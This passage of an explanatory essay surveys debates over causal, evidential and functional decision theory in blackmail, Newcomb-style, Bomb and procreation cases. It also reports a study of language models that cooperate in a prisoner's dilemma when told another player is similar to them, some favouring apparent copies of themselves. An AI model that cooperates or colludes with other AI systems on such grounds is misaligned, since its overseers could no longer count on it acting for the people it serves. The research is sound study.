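Systems that follow causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT both refuse to pay. The CDT system treats whether there is a scandal as already settled, so paying would only cost it $100 million. The FDT system takes into account that its answer to the message affects whether the message comes but not the 0.4% chance of a scandal, so it compares the two expected losses in the table.

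Both systems refuse, but their reasons imply different things about what would have happened if they had paid. By CDT's reasoning, the message would still have come, the scandal would still have happened, and the system would have lost another $100 million. This implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. By FDT's reasoning, the scandal would have happened without any message. The disagreement doesn't affect the choice here because the sender does not control the harm. In mechanical blackmail the sender does, so CDT recommends paying and FDT recommends refusing.

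Whether the EDT system pays also depends on the researcher's accuracy. Suppose he is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike. Scandals are so rare that most messages to refusers would be mistakes, and a refuser who got one would face only a 28% chance of a scandal. Refusing would cost about $43 million on average, so the EDT system would refuse. It pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. The homeowner is easier to exploit because the demand is tiny compared with the harm. If she followed EDT and thought the rumour equally likely to be true or false, she would pay any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

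### Evidentialist replies

The best-known defence of EDT against such cases is Ellery Eells's argument that agents who know themselves well enough rarely choose an act just for the good news it would bring. In the smoking case, a hidden condition makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer. If the condition works by producing a craving, a person who notices the craving already has evidence that she is at risk. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about her health, so EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the standard smoking case is unfair to EDT and advise philosophers to abandon it, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, and the correlation the agent is told about would not exist.

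According to Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual. Schwarz suspects that Ahmed thinks EDT never goes wrong. Ahmed also regards Newcomb's problem as science fiction, even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. An evidentialist could call the honest researcher who never errs science fiction too. But the homeowner's case shows that a predictor barely better than chance can be enough when the demand is small.

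Self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent in XOR blackmail. Even if she knows exactly how she reasons and that she is going to pay, paying is still good news once she has received the letter. She avoids this conclusion only if she gives paying a probability of zero, because she then cannot calculate what paying would be evidence for. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the causal decision theorist James Joyce, object that a theory of choice should not need someone else to identify the right act first.

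An evidentialist might instead point out that, among systems that receive the researcher's message, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million. Schwarz's defence of CDT in mechanical blackmail used a similar comparison. In XOR blackmail the comparison is misleading because the researcher writes only to payers without a scandal and refusers with one. A causal theorist can explain why it misleads by holding the scandal fixed and asking what payment would change. The case for paying an ordinary blackmailer must therefore also rest on that explanation rather than on who lost less.

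The most promising repair is to apply EDT to policies instead of acts, a change that Soares and Fallenstein propose for CDT. Before any message arrives, an agent that learns it has a policy of paying should expect to lose $100.2 million, compared with only $0.6 million for a policy of refusing. An agent that applies EDT to policies therefore refuses. It also refuses in mechanical blackmail, because having a policy of refusing is evidence that the blackmailer will leave it alone. Even an ordinary EDT agent that knew about the researcher in advance would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

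This version of EDT matches FDT in both blackmail cases, but it still treats all correlations alike. If a hidden condition made people both stubborn about demands and prone to heart disease, this EDT would treat adopting a policy of refusal as evidence of heart disease and count that against the policy. FDT would ignore that correlation but take the blackmailer's forecast into account, so it needs a way to tell the two kinds of correlation apart.

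### Simulations, arguments and markers

The clearest case of logical dependence is a simulation. If a blackmailer runs the target's source code on an imaginary letter, the simulation and the target carry out the same computation, so a target that would refuse the real letter also refuses in the simulation.

A threatener can predict what her target will do without simulating him if she has a good argument. Knowing only that he follows CDT, she can reason that a CDT agent pays when refusing would certainly leave him worse off, and conclude that he will pay. Her argument can be a few lines long even if he deliberates for hours. Her conclusion still depends on how his procedure works, because a sound argument could not have reached it if the procedure led him to refuse. A prediction based on a premise such as "most people pay" would not depend on his procedure in this way, since the premise could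 be true whatever he was going to do.

A forecast based on a statistical marker has little or no connection with the target's reasoning. Suppose a customer has noticed that members of a local trade association usually pay, so he threatens every member and nobody else. If 60% of owners who would pay are members and 2% of those who would refuse are, he threatens 60% of payers and 2% of refusers. In an earlier example with the same rates, a demand of $100 and a harm of $2,000, FDT recommended refusing. It does not do so here, because a member would still belong to the association if his answer to threats were different, so he would receive the threat either way. If the customer is sure to carry it out, the member should pay $100 to avoid losing $2,000.

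In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes this an objection to FDT. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and look only at where the agent comes from. She might also use the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box his favourite colour so that he will struggle to leave it behind. None of these methods runs or represents the agent's reasoning, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was meant to motivate the theory. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

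The concession is less damaging for threats, because the argument for refusing was always that it deters threateners, and refusing cannot deter those who choose their victims by nationality or membership. But if most real extortionists choose victims this way, FDT and CDT will usually recommend the same response.

A marker can also carry some information about reasoning. The association's members may have a record of paying because they think about threats much as this owner does. The record would then partly reflect the output of a procedure like his, and FDT might count it for the same reason it counts a copy. FDT includes no standard for how similar the procedures have to be.

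MacAskill objects that this makes FDT's recommendations change abruptly. In his example, a physical condition both inclines people to take one box and leads to money being in the opaque box. If the condition acts directly, FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If instead someone examines each person for the condition, infers who will take one box, and fills their boxes, FDT presumably recommends taking one box, although the condition still determines both events. Many cases fall between these two, including one where the examiner only half understands what she is doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in her understanding could reverse what a person should do.

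An FDT agent can soften the jump by weighing each possible dependence by its probability, as the "pragmatic" version of the theory does. As the examiner becomes more sophisticated, the agent becomes more confident that the forecast depends on his reasoning, and at some point refusal becomes the better choice. CDT agents also change their choices abruptly when a probability passes a threshold. But this weighting assumes that each forecast either depends on the agent's reasoning or does not, and that he is unsure which. If the examiner's understanding is itself partial, FDT needs an account of partial dependence.

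### Causal models of the forecast

Some recent work tries to draw the distinction with causal models. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) takes the usual graph, which has a variable for each event, and adds a variable for the mechanism that produces each event. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to how the agent is disposed to choose.

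MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. They illustrate the difference between these notions with agents that run identical source code. Under the physical notion, changing one agent's rule means changing what its own copy of the code compiles to, which doesn't affect the other agent. Under the logical notion, it means changing what that code compiles to everywhere, so both agents change.

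The blackmail cases show that choosing policies and counting logical causes are separate changes to CDT. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer examines the target as he is now, so his current policy physically affects her forecast. If he chooses a policy instead of an act, he will refuse even if he counts only physical causes. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher forecasts from the system's old source code. That code physically causes both the forecast and the system's present policy, so changing the policy would not physically affect the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly found that a version of CDT that chooses policies refuses in the ordinary case but pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there, the system must also count logical causes.

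The graphs also show what evidence each theory needs. MacDermott and colleagues note that an EDT agent can estimate an act's value by observing similar agents facing the same choice. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts and the predictor can't foresee the assignments. In XOR blackmail, records of past cases would show that nobody who paid after receiving a message had a scandal. A trial that made recipients pay or refuse at random would show that payment had no effect on scandals.

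Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a different experiment, which assigns people a decision theory instead of an act. A policy-maker might do this through education, and would want to know which theory gives the population the highest average utility. Let x be the small sum that only people who take both boxes receive, and z the large sum that depends on the prediction. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast two boxes if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains each person x and costs each person Δ × z on average. CDT therefore does better when

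Δ < x/z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this means a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Sjölander does not include FDT in his comparison, but on his assumptions any theory that makes everyone take one box does as well as EDT.

The formula separates a predictor's accuracy from her responsiveness. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education may do well in the current population. If a course in CDT turned everyone into two-boxers, her forecasts would stay the same, Δ would be zero, and the new two-boxers would be better off. A predictor who reads eye movements or brain activity might notice the change.

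The same test applies to threats. A trade body deciding whether to train owners to refuse should ask how much the training would reduce threats, not how often refusers have received them. If the training would not change the customer's forecasts, as when he bases them on membership, it would cost each threatened owner $1,900. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the training is a cause and fewer threats are an effect. The test does not settle what an owner should do once he has received a threat.

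Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, draws a similar distinction between kinds of predictor while keeping to CDT. He thinks people should take both boxes in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor exploits statistical patterns well enough for EDT to recommend one box. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious too. Someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so CDT itself recommends one box.

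Neal's argument covers simulations but not forecasts based on abstract argument, because those create no second mind. It also works less well for threats. Suppose the target of mechanical blackmail thinks he is as likely to be the blackmailer's simulation as the real man, and that in either case he cares about the real man's money. If he expects both versions to pay, then refusing would save $1,000 if he is the simulation and lose an extra $999,000 if he is real, so he pays. If he expects both to refuse, he can infer that the real man will never see a letter, so he must be the simulation, and he refuses because that stops the blackmailer from running the program. Either way he acts as he expected to, and CDT gives no clear reason to prefer one expectation to the other. An FDT target compares both versions paying with both refusing, and refuses.

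### Supposing that a computation gave a different answer

All these models take the arrows as given. To find them, an FDT agent would have to work out what else would be different if her decision procedure gave another answer. Since a procedure's answer to a given input is a mathematical fact, she would have to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. A method for doing this would be a theory of logical counterfactuals.

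Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator that takes any logical statement and adjusts the agent's probabilities as though that statement were true. For example, it could give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operator, so their formula requires someone to supply a graph of the dependences instead. They say that discovering these dependences is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Asking "What if I used a different decision function?" does not avoid the problem, because the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts something else.

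They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular forecast would change. But mathematicians usually do not know that the conjecture is false. A target who has worked out that he will refuse knows that "my procedure's answer is to pay" is false, and he still has to suppose it to compare his options.

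Schwarz raises three technical worries in *On Functional Decision Theory*:

- **Everything follows from a falsehood.** Mathematicians often suppose something in order to refute it, as when they assume that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work in this way, then anything at all would be true if the theory gave a different output. The opaque box would be empty, and it would contain a million, and it would contain a round square.
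- **The resulting probabilities may be incoherent.** The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposed output is false, yet she also treats it as true. Her beliefs then break the laws of probability, which the mathematical theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to support FDT requires her to obey.
- **The supposition has no clear limits.** It concerns what FDT outputs everywhere, not a particular event. Suppose the theory gives one answer in one problem and another answer in a second problem. When the agent changes the first answer, it is unclear whether she should keep the second. If she cannot, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

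MacAskill has a similar worry about the calculators. He argues that if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336, either every statement would be true or the laws of nature would be so different that atoms might not exist. Supposing such a world would not help anyone work out what a blackmailer would have predicted.

Schwarz also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's charge that CDT agents, too, have to imagine the impossible. A causal theorist who asks what would happen if you took one box imagines that your decision function outputs "one box" and that the predictor got it wrong. This is possible if the predictor is fallible, so the charge is strongest when the predictor is perfect and the problem rules out mistakes.

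Schwarz suggests that the agent could make a more ordinary supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents could exist, so the agent isn't supposing anything impossible. A target could then reason that if he were the kind of person who refuses, the blackmailer would probably have left him alone.

The change would also affect how far the dependence reaches, as one of Schwarz's cases shows. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends having children. His father was not predicting him. Their choices are linked only because, under FDT, he has to suppose a change in everyone who follows the theory. If he supposes only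 that he himself is the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice need not change. This narrower supposition would also weaken the FDT argument for cooperating with a copy, unless it came with a rule for when someone else counts as the same kind of agent. He would still need to know what else would be different if he were that kind of person, including whether his membership of a trade association would change.

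### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to avoid using a graph. The agent has mathematical descriptions of its own algorithm and its environment. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, then looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best one. If it finds none, it tries the next outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

In a simplified version of Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. There is a proof that the agent loses nothing if it refuses, because the researcher's copy of the algorithm would also refuse and he would not release the virus. There is no such proof for paying, because an agent that would pay receives the demand. The agent therefore refuses. It does not need to be told where its algorithm appears in the world, because the proof has to establish that.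 The method defines good choice but is not a usable program, since it assumes an ability to tell whether a proof exists. It also has trouble with chance events, for which there may be no proof of any particular outcome.

A deeper problem arises when a proof shows that the agent will not adopt some policy, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose someone uses the method to evaluate a simple program that always refuses to pay. One can prove that the program does not pay, and therefore also that if it pays, it loses nothing. If the search considers paying before refusing, it will recommend paying as the way to lose nothing. Researchers call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual. It is formally correct, but it doesn't show what would happen if the program paid.

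The method avoids this trap when it evaluates itself. If there were a proof that it would not adopt a policy, there would also be a proof that the policy led to the best outcome, and it would adopt the policy after all. So there can be no such proof unless arithmetic is inconsistent. This protects the ideal version of the algorithm, but it does not give a general theory of what would follow from a different output. Replacing proofs with conditional probabilities would bring back a problem with EDT, which cannot evaluate an act with probability zero.

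### Which algorithm is running

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, an FDT agent would have to identify the physical systems that run its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. They also mention an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A graph can represent that opponent with a random variable, but they know of no general method for constructing such a graph.

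MacAskill thinks there may be no right answer to whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would not, and omits it wherever an ordinary one would show it. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill sees no fact beyond these interpretations. If he is right, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and so is what FDT recommends.

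A functional decision theorist could answer that the two calculators do not need to run the same algorithm. Anyone who knows how the signs work can infer one display from the other, so both depend on the same sum. Likewise, if a blackmailer wrote "1" for refusal and "0" for payment, the forecast would still depend on the target's reasoning. This answers the objection about notation, but MacAskill has a broader concern. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because its states can be mapped onto a computation in many ways. Under some mapping, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output would then change the economy along with the forecast, and an agent following FDT would have to weigh both. To exclude such matches, Yudkowsky and Soares need an account of which mappings count, and MacAskill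 considers this their best reply.

### Language models told that they are alike

Large language models make the question less abstract because two of them can be copies of the same program. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond when told how similar they are to another player. Each model chose whether to cooperate or defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. The researchers varied the similarity score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times. For comparison, they ran versions in which they said the score was unavailable or did not mention similarity.

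Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores then had very different effects:

| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%; reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
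| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Chooses fairly randomly throughout; cooperation rises slowly |

With ten samples for each decision, a peak of 70% is seven cooperative choices, so small differences between scores mean little. The contrast between always defecting and always cooperating is much clearer.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model check each explanation for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important in all settings. Appeals to "superrationality", the idea that similar reasoners should expect to reach the same answer, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of explanations. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent.

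Some models, including GPT 5.4 mini, tended to reason like causal decision theorists and treated the other player's choice as independent of their own even at a score of 100%. Other models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that player would defect if the choices did not match. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under that assumption, if the score is b, the expected value is 2b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%.

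This reasoning fits EDT as well as FDT, because a score measures how often two agents agree, not why. Za, Panos and Cuheln ran a more direct test, cited by Kundu and colleagues, in which they told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation varied with this expectation of shared reasoning, not with whether the two players were the same model.

Other results suggest that a score's source has little effect on whether the models cooperate. Kundu and colleagues also calculated scores from the models' answers to existing tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas and scientific knowledge. The choice of test barely affected cooperation, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity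 themselves, they consistently rated it as high and cooperated more reliably than they did with the calculated scores. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who overestimates the similarity risks cooperating alone. A target who overestimates how closely a threatener's forecast matches their own reasoning may refuse when refusing does nothing to prevent the threat.

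## Whether to refuse once the threat has been made

The main objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is that it requires the target to refuse even after the threat has been made, when he can still avoid the harm by paying. He may be right that the threatener's forecast depended on his reasoning and still wonder why that should matter now.

### One dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz presses the objection with a case in which a blackmailer demands $1, once, to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. Refusing would not discourage any later threat, so the only reason to refuse is that he seldom threatens people who would refuse. But he has already threatened you, and nothing you do now will change that.

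If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under the refusal condition an FDT agent refuses only when this blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, raised the point about accuracy in October 2022. He wrote that if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people without considering how they will respond, an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand, and the theory gives the exact figure.

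Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. If the blackmailer threatens every payer but only one refuser in ten million, a policy of refusing costs ten cents on average and a policy of paying costs a dollar. An FDT agent therefore refuses even if she is the one refuser in ten million who is threatened, accepting ruin to save $1.

The refusal condition therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it. No human blackmailer is likely to be so accurate, so the feeling that refusing would be mad may come from experience with blackmailers whom an FDT agent would also pay. But some people will still find refusal mad even if they accept the stated error rate. They reject FDT's implication that the chance of receiving a threat matters to someone who has already received it.

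In 2020, another commenter passed on a reply from LessWrong, according to which the target may not know whether the threat he has received is real. To predict the target, the blackmailer has to consider what the target would do if threatened. The imagined target faces the same choice and has the same thoughts as a real one, so someone who seems to be facing a threat may be only hypothetical, and probably is if he refuses. Schwarz responded that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He thought he understood the reply, but he found no argument in it that this possibility was relevant to rational choice.

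### The Bomb case

MacAskill's version of the objection, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, has no threatener. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted you would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

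Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), you should take the right box and pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and didn't plant the bomb, so you pay nothing. A policy of taking the left box kills you once in a trillion trillion cases, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 nearly every time. The left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This comparison is the refusal condition, with the $100 as the demand and the bomb as the harm.

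MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy it. He also thinks a similar principle about near-certainty would serve as well if, as some say, nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. In mechanical blackmail, the target knows what each reply will lead to, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should pay.

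Demski defends taking the left box in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He judges a choice by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has seen anything. By those probabilities, the odds are a trillion trillion to one in favor of someone who takes the left box saving $100. If she does find the bomb, she is in his view like a gambler who takes a bet at those odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. He also thinks anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and should judge them by how they do across everything that process might produce.

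The comparison with the gambler leaves out the point in dispute, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still take the right box. She is more like a gambler who could walk away without paying. Demski could answer that the predictor offers such good odds only to people who would not walk away. Critics can accept this and still deny that it gives her a reason to take the left box.

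Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, your response to seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and even updateless decision theory (UDT) lets you take the right box. If it saw a bomb, you might be the simulation yourself. Someone who cares only about herself would then take the right box, since this saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is a simulation about to be switched off. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a real difficulty in applying UDT to humans.

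A slight doubt about the predictor can reverse FDT's verdict, as a slight doubt about a blackmailer can. If burning to death were as bad as losing $10 million, FDT would recommend paying the $100 even if you initially saw only a 1 in 50,000 chance that she would plant a bomb whatever you were disposed to do. Such doubts make FDT recommend burning to death over paying only in rare cases, but the recommendation is no less alarming in those cases.

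Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback. Once Parfit's hitchhiker has reached the city, he knows what each act will bring him, so the principle requires him to keep his $1,000. Drivers who foresee this leave him in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent-box problem, even though the two problems have exactly the same structure. They suggest that the difference may lie in how vividly each story presents the money or the danger, or in the feeling that it is wrong to betray someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

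Critics can instead distrust the intuition about the driver. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar case with nobody to betray. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years later, if being awake is worth more to you than a leg, FDT tells you to cut off the leg. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but it is much harder to feel that you ought to go through with it. People who think the hitchhiker should pay may be responding to his debt to the driver rather than to the driver's prediction.

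### Procreation

Schwarz also argues that FDT can make a life worse, using his case of the man deciding whether to have children. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so FDT tells him to have children even though they will make him miserable.

For example, suppose he values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 60, and never having existed at 0. Suppose also that he would certainly exist if FDT recommended having children, but would have only a 50% chance of existing if it recommended staying childless. Under FDT, having children is worth 60 and staying childless 50, so he has children. If a man with the same father follows CDT instead, he stays childless and has a life worth 100.

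One commenter on Schwarz's post argued in 2019 that the case leads to a regress, because the father would have needed an FDT father with the same dilemma, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. Another commenter, James, argued that the father's existence, unlike the son's, did not depend on his own choice, so the father would have stayed childless and there would be no son. Schwarz replied that the son only needs some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that this belief could be false.

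A third commenter called the comparison unfair because staying childless means a good life for the CDT agent and no life for the FDT agent. This objection assumes FDT's view of the choice. A causal theorist would reply that both men already exist and would have good lives if they stayed childless.

The case of the father and son does not count against refusing threats in general, because a target who takes into account only forecasts of his own behaviour can accept Schwarz's verdict on it and still refuse to pay a blackmailer.

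### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on an argument from success. They write that anyone should be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They argue that it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct and parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

Whether FDT agents get more depends on which people we compare. Suppose a million people would pay the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail and a million would refuse. She demands $1,000 from every payer and 0.09% of refusers, threatening each with a loss of $1,000,000.

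| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People she threatens | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Loss for each person she threatens | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss across the group | $1,000 | $900 |

Payers do far better than refusers among people who have received the letter, but refusers do slightly better across everyone. Schwarz accepted in 2019 that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on a population average. He thought a better test was which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. CDT generally does better on that test, though he admitted he could not prove the test was the right one.

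A person who looked like a refuser but paid when threatened would do better than either group. If the blackmailer threatened 900 in a million such people, their average loss would be 90 cents. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that being thought irrational is what helps in these cases. Schwarz agreed, but thought there was also a sense in which it would help to have been irrational all along. A target may be able to appear stubborn and then pay if the blackmailer judges by manner or reputation, but only real refusers will look like refusers to a blackmailer who reads people's reasoning accurately.

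### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper hoped to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument. He simulated populations of agents that play a game repeatedly. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and changed 0.1% to a random type. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed.

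The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got 1. The 10,000 agents were divided equally among unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors (which stood for CDT agents) and FDT agents. Before each game, every player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents had an expected payoff of 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents then took over the population.

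This depended on how accurate the signal was. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. FDT agents began to dominate at about 65% accuracy. They could also take over when they started as a small minority, but only if mutations kept adding to their numbers.

The second game was the transparent-box problem, which is closer to a threat because the agent sees the result of the forecast before choosing. The large prize was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents earned 9,910 on average and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. With these prizes, FDT agents earn more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 53%. FDT agents also quickly dominated in three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies, including one in which the predictor was right only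 69% of the time.

In the third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. Topper concedes that his CDT agents were somewhat shallow in this game, because they did not try to predict one another.

None of the games in Topper's simulation involves blackmail. If one included a blackmailer with fixed error rates, refusers would earn more when the refusal condition held and payers would earn more when it did not, which both sides already accept. The program also scores agents on everything that happens to them, including the full boxes that predictors offer only to certain types. Schwarz already grants that FDT does better on this measure, so the results cannot show that it is the right measure for judging an act. The study does show that FDT's advantage can persist with moderately accurate predictors, which helps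 answer a different doubt.

### Predictors that reward irrationality

Causal theorists usually explain the success of people who take one box by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design a problem to reward any theory, however bad. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose the act that comes first alphabetically. Its followers would prosper if a predictor paid them for following it, but this would not make the theory correct.

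Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how people reach their decisions. Anyone who will predictably take one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the blackmail problem fair too, because a blackmailer who wants money leaves alone anyone who will predictably refuse, whether because of FDT, pride or a misreading of the letter.

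Bentham's Bulldog replies with a predictor who gives a million dollars to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair, since the prize depends on what people would do in a different problem. That objection would not apply to ordinary blackmail, where the threat depends on how the target would respond to it.

Schwarz sees a deeper problem with the definition of fairness, which requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. If "depend" means the behaviour is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means the behaviour causes the outcome, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz therefore sees no neutral standard by which FDT wins, since it comes out ahead only if "depend" has the meaning FDT gives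 it.

Demski offers a more precise standard, using games with a single player who may have to choose at several points with limited information. Such games cannot represent a reward for following a particular theory, so the question of fairness does not arise. UDT selects the plan with the highest expected value at the start of the game. CDT also requires each part of the plan to be best from the point where the player reaches it, as in subgame perfection. Measured by expected value at the start, UDT therefore does best. But fitting a blackmailer into a one-player game requires letting the target's plan determine the blackmailer's forecast, and a causal theorist can object to that step.

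### The act, the disposition and the agent to build

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish what it is rational to do, what disposition it is good to have, and what kind of agent someone should build. The first two can differ, as they do for the restaurant owner. Suppose his customer threatens 60% of payers and 5% of refusers, as before, and posts the story after 30% of refusals. A disposition to pay costs the owner $60 on average and a disposition to refuse costs $30, so it is better to be a refuser. Once the customer has made the threat, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $600 on average, so paying has the better effects.

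MacAskill proposes "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and anything else by their expected effects. On this view, the owner should be the kind of person who refuses, even though this rational disposition will sometimes lead him to act irrationally. Parfit takes the same view of threats in arguing against Gauthier.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation between judging dispositions and judging acts. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A CDT target would pay not to receive the letter, whereas an FDT target has no reason to avoid it. Demski argues that the separation does not answer this argument, because CDT and EDT would often recommend adopting FDT for future problems, while FDT recommends itself.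 He thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts. MacAskill's owner, by contrast, must accept that the best disposition produces acts he considers mistaken.

MacAskill notes that which decision theory to build into an agent depends on the world the agent will live in. A parent who knew that long-dead predictors had already filled the boxes, and knew what was in them, would want her child to follow CDT. In a world that burned FDT agents at the stake, any other theory would be better. He also doubts that a real agent would do best by following any of these theories, since nobody could do the calculations at every moment. People use rough rules, and "never pay blackmailers" might be a good one even if no theory recommends it every time.

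### FDT as a theory of commitment

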